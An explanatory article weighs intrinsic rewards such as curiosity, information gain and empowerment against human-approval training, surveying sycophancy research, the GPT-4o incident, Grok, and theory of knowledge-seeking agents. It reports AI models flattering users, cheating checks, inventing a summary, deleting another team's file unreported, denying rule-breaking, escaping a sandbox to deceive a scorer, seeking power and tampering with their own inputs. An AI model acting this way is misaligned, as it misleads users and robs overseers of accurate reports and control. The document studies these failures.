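# Can Truth-Seeking Rewards Replace Human Approval in AI Training?

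## Human approval, curiosity, information gain and empowerment as rewards

Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude in several stages, and in one of them they reward the model for answers that people like. This stage usually uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF did a great deal to make language models usable by the public, but it has a known weakness. People like to hear that they are right, so a model can raise its score by agreeing with them.

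One possible remedy is a reward that contains no human opinion. The candidates come mostly from robotics and the theory of learning agents. Since 1990, researchers in these fields have built programs that earn reward for encountering something unexpected, for learning, or for having many options open. The dispute is over the alignment target, which is what training aims at when it is meant to make an AI behave as people want. Approval training aims at a person's judgment of an answer, while training for curiosity or accurate prediction aims at a relation between the AI and the world, which involves people only if the designer includes them.

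### How approval training works

Developers first train a language model to predict text, by showing it an enormous amount of text and adjusting it to give high probability to the word that actually comes next. This training alone does not make the model an assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" straight after this stage, the model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model that had been through the later stages of training gave only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

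Some of that change comes from imitation, in which developers train the model on questions paired with good answers. Approval training comes next. It starts with people comparing answers, because most people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from a public dataset called PRISM. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, said that this was as of its last update, and advised checking recent sources because political positions change. The user preferred the longer answer. Labellers often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly keep only which answer was preferred.

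Developers then train a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would choose. It gives every answer a score r, and turns a pair of scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and there is no value of r at which an answer counts as true. Lambert notes that the winning answer is often only better than the alternative offered, and that both may be wrong.

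Truth can influence the reward model only through the judgement of the people who compared the answers. In the South African example, the winning answer named Ramaphosa, but it was also longer and more modest, and it included advice. A reward model fitted to many thousands of such comparisons will assign higher scores to every feature that tended to go with winning.

In the last step the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

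average of r(answer) − τ × KL(new chatbot ‖ original chatbot)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and τ sets how heavily drift counts. Liu and colleagues explain why the penalty is there. Without it the chatbot may move far from the model it started as and exploit weaknesses of the reward model, with no real gain in quality.

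Approval training is now only one of the methods used after the text-prediction stage. Lambert lists it alongside imitation and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs the code. Verifiable rewards need no human rater, but they do need an answer key or a test, and many questions people ask a chatbot have neither. An intrinsic reward is computed from the agent's own predictions, beliefs or options, and much of its appeal is that it needs no rater or answer key.

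### Sycophancy and reward hacking

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it among the faults that RLHF can amplify, along with labellers' biases, errors in the reward model and a preference for long answers. If people choose the supportive and confident answer somewhat more often than the accurate one, the reward model learns that preference, and reinforcement learning then makes the chatbot more likely to give such answers. At least one deployed chatbot has shown the fault in an extreme form. Instructions to labellers do not reliably prevent it, because few people who write them think of it. It is also an open question whether the person who wrote a question should be allowed to judge the answers to it.

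Reward hacking is a broader fault, in which a model scores well on the reward without doing what its designers intended, as when a coding model tampers with the tests it has to pass. In *Lecture 9* of his course on the subject, Lambert treats reward hacking and sycophancy as two results of optimising too hard for an imperfect measure, and describes an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) that shows the pattern. Asking people at every step would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models, or proxies, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its choices, and then optimised a chatbot against the proxies. The proxy's score kept climbing, while the large model's score peaked and then fell. With larger proxies, the fall came later and was milder.

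That experiment concerns the gap between what people prefer and what the reward model predicts they prefer. More data and bigger reward models narrow it. Sycophancy comes largely from a different gap, between what people prefer and what is true. More preference data can't close that gap, because even a perfect reward model of raters who enjoy flattery would reward flattery. This is why there is interest in rewards that don't depend on raters at all.

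### Surprise

Picture an agent that acts, receives observations, and keeps a model of the world from which it predicts what it will observe next. The simplest intrinsic reward is for observations that the model failed to predict:

surprise = −log₂ p(observation)

Here p is the probability that the agent's model assigned to the observation beforehand. An observation with probability 1 carries 0 bits of surprise, one with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits.

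The idea goes back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1990 described an agent with a reward proportional to its prediction errors (closely related to the logarithm above). He reasoned that the agent would go where its predictions were bad, improve them with practice, and move on as the reward there ran out. Schmidhuber (1991) identified the flaw himself in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*. Some things never become predictable, so an agent rewarded for errors will settle wherever the world is random and collect reward indefinitely without learning anything. Later researchers named this the noisy TV problem.

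### Learning progress and information gain

Schmidhuber's repair was to reward improvement. He defined curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment", and on that definition errors matter only if they shrink:

learning progress = earlier average error − recent average error

He tried the idea in a small artificial world with 100 states, partly random and partly regular. The error on the regular part fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random, because the agent soon stopped spending time on states where it could not improve. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016), in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, propose that something similar drives infants. A baby has little interest in whether the walls will move, which is too easy to predict, or in the colour of the next car to pass the window, which nobody can learn to predict.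 She spends her time on how her own hand moves when she sends it a command, because that is hard to predict at first but learnable.

In Schmidhuber's main version, deterioration counts as negative reward, so an agent loses at least as much reward by forgetting a skill as it gains by relearning it. If only improvements counted, the agent could gain reward by forgetting skills and relearning them. The same paper sketches a variant without this protection, which rewards the absolute size of the expected change in the predictor's output.

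Information gain gets at learning more directly, by comparing what the agent believed before an observation with what it believes after. Suppose θ stands for the possible ways the world might work, and the agent has a probability for each. Then

information gain = KL(new belief ‖ old belief) = Σ new(θ) × log₂ [new(θ) / old(θ)]

with the sum running over all the possibilities. Schmidhuber and colleagues put this into a working agent in 1995, according to his own history of the field (Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, which dates the successive versions). Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, later worked out how an ideal agent would plan to collect as much of it as possible. They proved that the gain to expect from an action equals the mutual information between θ and the coming observation, that is,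 how many bits the observation can be expected to reveal about how the world works. If it can reveal nothing, the expected reward is zero, however unpredictable the observation may be. This is why information gain escapes the trap that catches surprise.

The reward for information gain also shrinks as an agent learns. For a coin of unknown bias, the expected total information grows only with the logarithm of the number of flips, so each doubling adds roughly the same small amount. The reward for learning progress also shrinks, and an agent that has mastered its surroundings earns nothing more from either reward unless it finds new surroundings.

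Information gain measures how much an agent's belief changes, even if the change is away from the truth, so a convincing lie can earn as much reward as a fact. Sun and colleagues ran 1,000 random draws from a distribution with three outcomes. The sum of the step-by-step gains rose steadily, while the agent's net distance from its starting belief rose and fell because some observations moved the belief back toward where it began. An agent that updates correctly cannot plan to earn extra reward from these reversals, because the step-by-step gains add up, in expectation, to the total gain from start to finish. This is not guaranteed for an agent that updates incorrectly.

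The measure also depends on what the designer lists among the unknowns. If the agent's hypotheses concern only whether some quantity is positive or negative, only its sign can count as knowledge. Learning progress requires less setup because a record of past errors is enough, which helps explain its popularity with people who build robots.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, started from a different observation, that very different creatures seem to do well by keeping their options open. Sugar gives a bacterium more time to move about, rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more things to do. Players of the board game Othello improved once they learned to value mobility, the number of moves available to them. Counting moves is too crude, though, because several moves may come to the same thing. So they proposed to count distinguishable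 results:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

A is a sequence of actions, S is what the agent's sensors read afterwards, and I(A; S) is their mutual information, the number of bits the reading gives about the actions. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions p(a) over action sequences. An agent whose actions make no difference to what it senses has zero empowerment. An agent that can reliably bring about any of N distinguishable states has log₂ N bits of empowerment (*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, 2026). Actions with the same effect count as one.

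Whether two actions are distinguishable depends on the agent's sensors. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left or right hand. These count as one action for an agent that sees only which page is open, but as two if it can also feel its hands.

Empowerment measures what an agent could do, not what it will do or has learned. The mix of actions that attains the maximum is used to measure the agent's situation. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, that this mix differs from how an empowerment-driven agent actually behaves. Such an agent moves to places where it has many options, but it need never use them.

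The actions and sensors in the formula need not belong to the AI. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) computes the same kind of quantity for a person who shares a space with a robot, treating the robot's behaviour as part of the person's surroundings. If human empowerment is the reward, the AI receives more reward when the person's options grow.

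### A screen, a box and a switch

A small example shows how these quantities differ. An agent has a screen, a sealed box and a switch in front of it. The screen shows one of eight digits, chosen at random each second, and the agent already knows how the screen works. The box holds a ball that is equally likely to be red or blue. The switch has four positions, and the agent has used it many times. The example ignores the agent's freedom to look away or keep the box shut, which would itself be a small source of empowerment.

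Each new digit has a probability of 1/8, so it produces −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits of surprise, and a hundred digits produce 300. The agent's beliefs about how the screen works do not change, so the information gain is zero. The agent's average error stays at 3 bits, so there is no learning progress. Nothing the agent does affects the digits, so the screen adds no empowerment.

If the agent opens the box and sees a red ball, which had a probability of 1/2, the surprise is 1 bit. Its belief changes from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 0), so the information gain is 1 × log₂(1 / (1/2)) = 1 bit. A second look provides no further information because the agent already knows the colour. The agent could not choose the colour, so it had no empowerment over it.

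The agent knows exactly what each position of the switch does, so it is never surprised and learns nothing. But it can bring about any of four distinguishable states, which gives it log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment for as long as the switch works. If two of the positions looked alike and lit the same lamp, there would be three distinguishable states, and the agent would have about 1.6 bits.

| | Surprise | Information gain | Learning progress | Empowerment |
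|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen with random digits | 3 bits, every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sealed box | 1 bit, once | 1 bit, once | 1 bit, once | 0 |
| Familiar switch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 bits, while it works |

An agent rewarded for surprise would watch the screen indefinitely. An agent rewarded for information gain or learning progress would open the box and then have nothing left to do in the room. An agent rewarded for empowerment would stay by the switch and, if it could, stop anyone from taking it away.

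Information gain at the screen is zero because of what the designer chose to count as unknown. Sun and colleagues let θ stand for fixed facts about the environment, such as the rule by which the screen picks its digits. If the designer also counted the current digit as an unknown, each glance would resolve 3 bits of uncertainty. A new digit would appear every second, so the agent would keep watching the screen, as the surprise-seeker does.

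### Seeking observations and predicting them

"Truth-seeking" can describe two different training set-ups that use the formula for surprise, −log p, with opposite signs. In Liu and colleagues' formulation, a language model in its first stage of training minimises −log p of the text it sees, so it gets a better score when it expected that text. A surprise-seeking agent maximises −log p of what it observes, so it gets a better score when it finds something it did not expect.

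Schmidhuber's machines had both a predictor and a separate controller. The predictor learned to make accurate predictions. The controller chose the actions, so only it could influence what happened next, and it earned reward from the predictor's errors or from their decline.

The screen example illustrates the difference. A model scored on its predictions does best by giving each of the eight digits its correct probability of 1/8, which results in an average loss of 3 bits per digit. If it put 1/2 on the digit seven and split the rest evenly, its average loss would rise to about 3.5 bits. Scores with this property, under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected result, are called proper scoring rules. A model scored this way has no incentive to seek out the screen, because it only predicts whatever appears.

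That arrangement is safe only if the model has no say in what it must predict. If it can choose, a blank wall earns it more reward than the screen, because the wall is easier to predict. A reward for accuracy then encourages the model to seek out predictable surroundings and, in the worst case, to make the world more predictable.

### Three questions for any reward

An intrinsic reward has no term for the user's opinion, so it gives a chatbot no direct incentive to flatter. But developers may add it to approval training instead of replacing that training. Schmidhuber's general scheme combines an external reward with an intrinsic one, and a chatbot built that way would still be under pressure to please, depending on how much weight the developer gave to approval. A curious chatbot might also learn that a pleased user keeps talking and so keeps supplying observations.

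An agent can game human approval by giving answers that look better than they are. If the reward is computed from the agent's own predictions, it can instead seek out random noise, which never stops being surprising, or forget things and relearn them. Such a reward can also fail because the list of unknowns was badly chosen. Removing the human rater removes someone who might have noticed these problems.

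Approval training can give the AI some reason to protect people, because raters can mark down dangerous answers, though their judgement about harm is patchy. Rewards for surprise, information gain and learning progress include no such judgement. Neither does a reward for empowerment when the options are the AI's own, and it may make the AI more dangerous. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that maximising empowerment can lead directly to power-seeking, the acquisition of resources, options or control beyond what the task requires, even where power brings no other reward. A reward for human empowerment does take people into account, but the designer still has to decide which people, and which of their options, count.

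## Sycophancy, reward hacking and Grok: the record of deployed chatbots

A replacement for approval training has to outperform it in practice, so the size and source of its faults matter. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) identified one source of sycophancy early. It found that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. That preference makes flattery unsurprising, but it is less obvious why chatbots often flatter more after approval training than before it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) offers an explanation in several theorems, along with tests on publicly available reward models.

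### Why approval training increases agreement

Suppose a user states a false belief. Some of the answers the chatbot might give agree with it, and the rest correct it. Let p be the probability of an agreeing answer before approval training starts. The training objective rewards high scores and penalises drift from the original chatbot. Its exact solution multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here r is the reward model's score and β is 1/τ, so a large β means that training pushes hard. Shapira and colleagues prove that

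change in probability of agreeing = p × (1 − p) × (M_agree − M_correct) / M_all

where M_agree is the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing answers, M_correct is the same average over the corrections, and M_all is the average over all answers.

Suppose the chatbot agrees 30% of the time at first, and every agreeing answer scores 1 while every correction scores 0. With β = 1, the change is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1) / 1.52, or about 0.24, so agreement rises to 54%. With β = 2, it rises to 76%, even though the raters' preference is the same and only the training pressure differs. The increase also depends on p × (1 − p). If the chatbot was reliable on the fact and at first agreed only 1% of the time, β = 1 would raise agreement to just 2.7%. Sycophancy should therefore grow most on questions where the model's initial answers were most uncertain.

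Shapira and colleagues point out that light and heavy training can have opposite effects on sycophancy. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, an unusually charming one, scores 5. Corrections have the higher average, and light training (β = 0.1) slightly reduces agreement, from 30% to 29%. Heavier training (β = 1) raises it to 71%, because the charming answers are weighted by e^5, or about 148, and outweigh the rest. A developer who looked only at average scores would have expected training to reduce sycophancy.

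The reward model's scores come from human comparisons, and only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can make the two groups' average scores differ. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer in these pairs. If the reward model can fit people's choices exactly, this average is positive if and only if agreeing answers get the higher mean score. If the fit is imperfect, the average has to exceed a margin for error, not just zero.

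Averaging log-odds gives a lot of weight to lopsided choices, so a few comparisons in which people firmly reject the flattering answer can outweigh many in which they mildly prefer it. For example, agreeing answers might win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because the user's mistake there is dangerous. The average log-odds would then be about −0.09, and the reward model would slightly favour correction.

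The bias is towards whatever each user believes, so a dataset with equal numbers of users on each side of an issue does not cancel it. The reward model can learn from both sides that agreement is good. The theorems assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, which real training lacks, so sycophancy could be stronger or weaker in practice than the formula predicts.

Raters may favour agreement because a supportive answer feels better, even when they don't share the user's belief, or because they hold the same misconception as the user. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it is, but they have not tested this.

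### Tests and a possible correction

The researchers tested whether reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from existing benchmarks and added a user's mistaken opinion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In another version, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each question, they generated 64 answers with instructions to agree with the user and 64 with instructions to correct the user, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged the model.

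So on most questions these reward models favoured the truth, even when the user leaned the other way. This is better than the usual complaints about RLHF suggest, but a reward that favours a falsehood on a third of such questions is still a poor guide. The questions also had known answers. When a user asks about a quarrel or a business plan, raters have less to stop them from rewarding agreement.

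A second test used the reward model to select among several answers to each question. As the number of answers grew, the selected ones became more sycophantic where agreement had scored higher, and less so where correction had. This is partly built in, since selecting by score tends to favor whatever scores well. Reassuringly, the pattern also held when the answers used to measure the score gap came from one model and the answers to select from came from another. A chatbot trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its predecessor.

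The correction that Shapira and colleagues propose is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

penalty = the larger of 0 and (1/β) × log(M_agree / M_correct)

In the first example above, with β = 1, the penalty is 1 point. Agreeing answers then score 0, like the corrections, so agreement stays at 30%. Of all the ways to stop training from increasing agreement, this one changes the finished chatbot least, but it doesn't reduce the original 30%.

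The penalty needs a detector that can recognise agreement, including agreement conveyed through emphasis. If the detector is noisy, the chatbot could learn to exploit its errors. The formula also applies only to prompts that contain a false belief, so somebody has to know which beliefs are false. That is feasible for trivia, but much harder for many of the questions on which people want a chatbot's advice. Penalising all agreement would punish the chatbot for agreeing with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they report that Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement when selecting among answers.

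They conclude that sycophancy is a feature of people's preferences, and count this in favour of feedback from written rules or other models. Even unbiased raters might not be enough. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a small model so that its good answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its poor ones did not. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model standing in for human raters, then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4.1 was not biased towards the word, and when two answers had similar content, it ranked the one without "AI" higher 79% of the time.

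Approval training nonetheless raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%. The word and quality occurred together in the winning answers, so the reward model learned to score both highly. When the researchers chose the highest-scoring of several answers, nine other biases also grew, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and talk of self-preservation. The researchers had deliberately created the link between bias and quality, and the amplification disappeared when they removed that link. It is unknown how often such links arise by accident.

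### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure in a product is OpenAI's. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. By Sunday the 27th, it knew something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

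OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that, as well as complimenting users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user on the company's forum complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users who press these buttons are rating answers to their own questions, an arrangement that Shapira and colleagues suspect produces the most sycophancy. OpenAI believed the update's combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", but did not say what that signal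 was.

This was an early assessment, and the update also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the buttons contributed. The episode does suggest that the amount of training on user approval matters, since earlier versions of GPT-4o had also learned from signals about what users liked without becoming this sycophantic.

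OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem. The company gave the model to a small number of users, and their ratings and usage showed that they liked it. But the new reward had trained the model to be liked, so these measures couldn't reveal that it had become too good at winning approval. The company's automated tests also looked fine, but none of those it required before a launch measured sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

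Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said that behaviour problems could now block a release even when user ratings were good. Its earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, so measuring it helps only if people come to regret being flattered.

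Users may be slow to complain about a sycophantic chatbot, or may not complain at all. In experiments that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and trusted it more.

### Cheating when a program gives the reward

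The problems described so far involve human opinion. In mathematics and coding, developers already avoid relying on it by having a program check the work. This leaves little room for sycophancy, since flattery can't change the result of a unit test, but models can still hack the reward.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight situations where they could score well by doing something their users did not want. In one, the model had to solve a coding problem and pass a set of tests, one of which required a wrong output, so it could pass them all only by writing deliberately incorrect code. In another, the model had to summarise several articles, one of which was missing, and a program checked only the format of its answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the missing article, read the checking program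 and made up a summary. In a third, the model had to record sales on the last day of the quarter, with too few valid sales to meet its quota.

Every leading model the researchers tested cheated at least some of the time in most of the eight situations. Grok 4 cheated most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 cheated least. To see whether training was responsible, the researchers compared four pairs of models. In each pair, the second model was the first after further reinforcement learning, largely on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. The second model cheated more in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a model that had cheated in 10% of cases would now cheat in 13% to 27%. The average increase was 301% in the coding situations and 43% in the others, which fits the idea that models carry over behavior from the kind of work they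 trained on.

Part of the rise reflects skill, because some of the weaker models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. Automatic checking was also not the only change in some of the pairs, which also trained with reward models on a wider range of tasks. Still, the models can't have been cheating to win human approval, because only code scored the test.

Telling models exactly which trick to avoid reduced cheating in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose cheating rate was already low. The instruction did not eliminate cheating, and a developer who can name the trick in advance usually has an easier fix.

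Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026, covers newer models than that study. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated at an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent told to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

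| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

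The order of models with similar rates means little because the uncertainty is wide, running from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself. But no plausible error would explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%, and even two models from Google differ widely. OpenAI's training, whatever it involved, got GPT-6.2 Astra's rate on these tasks below 1%. An intrinsic reward has to compete with that result, because beating the GPT-4o of April 2025 would prove very little.

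A low score on a test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues rarely saw models mention this suspicion, but they had limited access to the models' reasoning, and a model can suspect a test without writing that down. Circumstances also affect how often models cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among those that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. On a new problem without teammates' work, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted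 cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.

Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated doesn't help much. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five models cybersecurity exercises with clear rules, and all five tried to get round them, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI asked models about such attempts, the models did not reliably admit to them and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood what was allowed.

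The consequences can also reach beyond the test. In July 2026, as Faisal recounts, OpenAI agents being tested on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), concludes from findings like these that any reward reduces the many things people want from an answer to one number, so very different answers can earn the same score. A human rater may fail to distinguish a confident answer from a correct one. A program that checks only the final result can't distinguish a sound derivation from a lucky guess with invented working. When an AI model does the rating, the chatbot can learn that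 model's blind spots. On this view, changing the source of the reward changes which faults the chatbot learns to exploit.

That is a hypothesis, and the wide spread in Gray Swan's results suggests that good engineering matters a lot. But the hypothesis applies with some force to intrinsic rewards. Information gain, unlike a unit test for code, isn't designed to measure whether the output does what the user needs, so a chatbot could score highly on it while doing its job badly.

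### Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, might seem to have tried truth-seeking rewards already. Musk, who argues that a curious AI would want to protect humanity, presented Grok 3 in February 2025 as a "maximally truth-seeking AI". Grok's record since then has been poor, and critics of the idea often cite it.

The first trouble came within days, when users asked Grok who the biggest spreader of misinformation was and turned on a setting that displays the model's reasoning. According to United Nations University's *Grok 3's Brush with Censorship*, the reasoning mentioned an instruction not to name Musk or Donald Trump. Screenshots showed that the instruction was to ignore sources saying the two men spread misinformation. The news site TechCrunch reproduced the behaviour. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, blamed a single employee and said that neither he nor Musk had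 been involved. The company withdrew the instruction.

In July 2025 Grok made antisemitic accusations and called itself "MechaHitler". *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* connects the posts to an instruction that allowed Grok to make "politically incorrect" claims if it had good evidence for them. The piece is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues against building superhuman AI. Musk attributed the posts to Grok being "too eager to please and be manipulated". Grok also sometimes answered as though it were Musk, and xAI eventually instructed it not to look up what he, the company or Grok itself had said on controversial topics. Musk then proposed training later versions on text from which xAI had removed material it considered harmful to the model's thinking.

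If Musk was right about the cause, the July posts were a case of sycophancy, in which a model that tended to please users was instructed to be provocative and complied with users who wanted this. The same fault made GPT-4o call people divine, and it could produce much uglier output in a model with different instructions.

Grok's later results are no better. It had the highest average rate of cheating across the eight situations that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues devised. In the one with the missing article, telling the models to skip any task they could not do reduced the rate of made-up answers to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. Grok 4.7 later cheated in half of its runs on Gray Swan's test. These tests measure how a model behaves when it is tempted to cut corners and are weak evidence of how accurately it answers factual questions, but inventing summaries of articles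 that don't exist still fits poorly with Grok's reputation.

None of this tests an intrinsic reward. A system prompt instruction is text that the model reads before it answers, and the company can change it in an afternoon, whereas a reward changes the model itself during training. A developer can train a model entirely to please people and then instruct it to seek the truth, but the instruction will be one more request that the model tries to satisfy. The accounts of the February and July incidents describe such instructions and mention no reward for curiosity, information gain or accurate prediction.

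A real test would take two copies of the same model, train one on approval and the other on an intrinsic reward, and keep everything else the same. Grok differs from ChatGPT and Claude in its training text, its instructions and its owner's tastes. If xAI trained it on the usual mixture of approval and checked answers, its behaviour is evidence about that mixture, and neither its failures nor its successes count for or against curious AI. If xAI did include some intrinsic reward, an outsider would need to know how heavily it was weighted before drawing any conclusion.

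The February incident shows a limit that would apply to any reward. Even if xAI had rewarded Grok 3 only for information gain, the same employee could have added the same line to its instructions, and a model that followed its instructions would still have left Musk and Trump out of its answer.

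## Proofs about agents that want only knowledge

Grok is weak evidence, because outsiders don't know what its training rewarded. Theorists can avoid that problem by defining an agent with an exact goal on paper and working out what it would do. Around 2011 the French computer scientist Laurent Orseau began to define knowledge-seeking agents, whose only goal is to learn which world they are in. He and his colleagues argued that such an agent would gain nothing from the shortcuts that corrupt most other goals. One of those colleagues, Marcus Hutter, later helped to prove that an agent that explores a dangerous world thoroughly enough will be destroyed or incapacitated.

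The agents are variants of AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI treats every computer program that could be producing its observations as a hypothesis about the world. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−n), so simpler worlds get more weight. AIXI discards the programs whose output doesn't match its observations and picks the action with the highest expected reward across the rest.

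No computer can do this exactly, since there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever finish. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, proved that a program can get close to an ideal knowledge-seeker by repeatedly revising its choice, although it can never determine whether it has run long enough. So the results in this field describe what an agent would do with unlimited computing power.

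### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what happens when an agent can tamper with its own senses. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent sends out an action and a program for the box. The box runs the program on whatever the world sends back, and the agent sees only the result. At first the program passes everything through unchanged. The agent has to discover the box by experiment.

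The box stands for any shortcut a capable machine could use to tamper with its own inputs, such as rewiring the hardware that issues its reward. Flattery is a related but milder shortcut, because the chatbot gets approval by influencing the rater instead of improving the answer.

Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ only in their goals. The reward-seeker receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects if it leaves a real box alone. Using the box is worth at least P × 1, even if the attempt earns nothing in worlds that have no box. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, which allows the agent a perfect score in worlds without one. The agent will therefore use the box once

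P > P × r + 1 − P, which rearranges to P > 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. An agent that earns nothing in the real world needs P to exceed only one half, while one that already averages 0.9 needs P to exceed about 91%. The derivation assumes the worst case for cheating and the best case for honesty, so a real agent would normally start cheating at a lower P.

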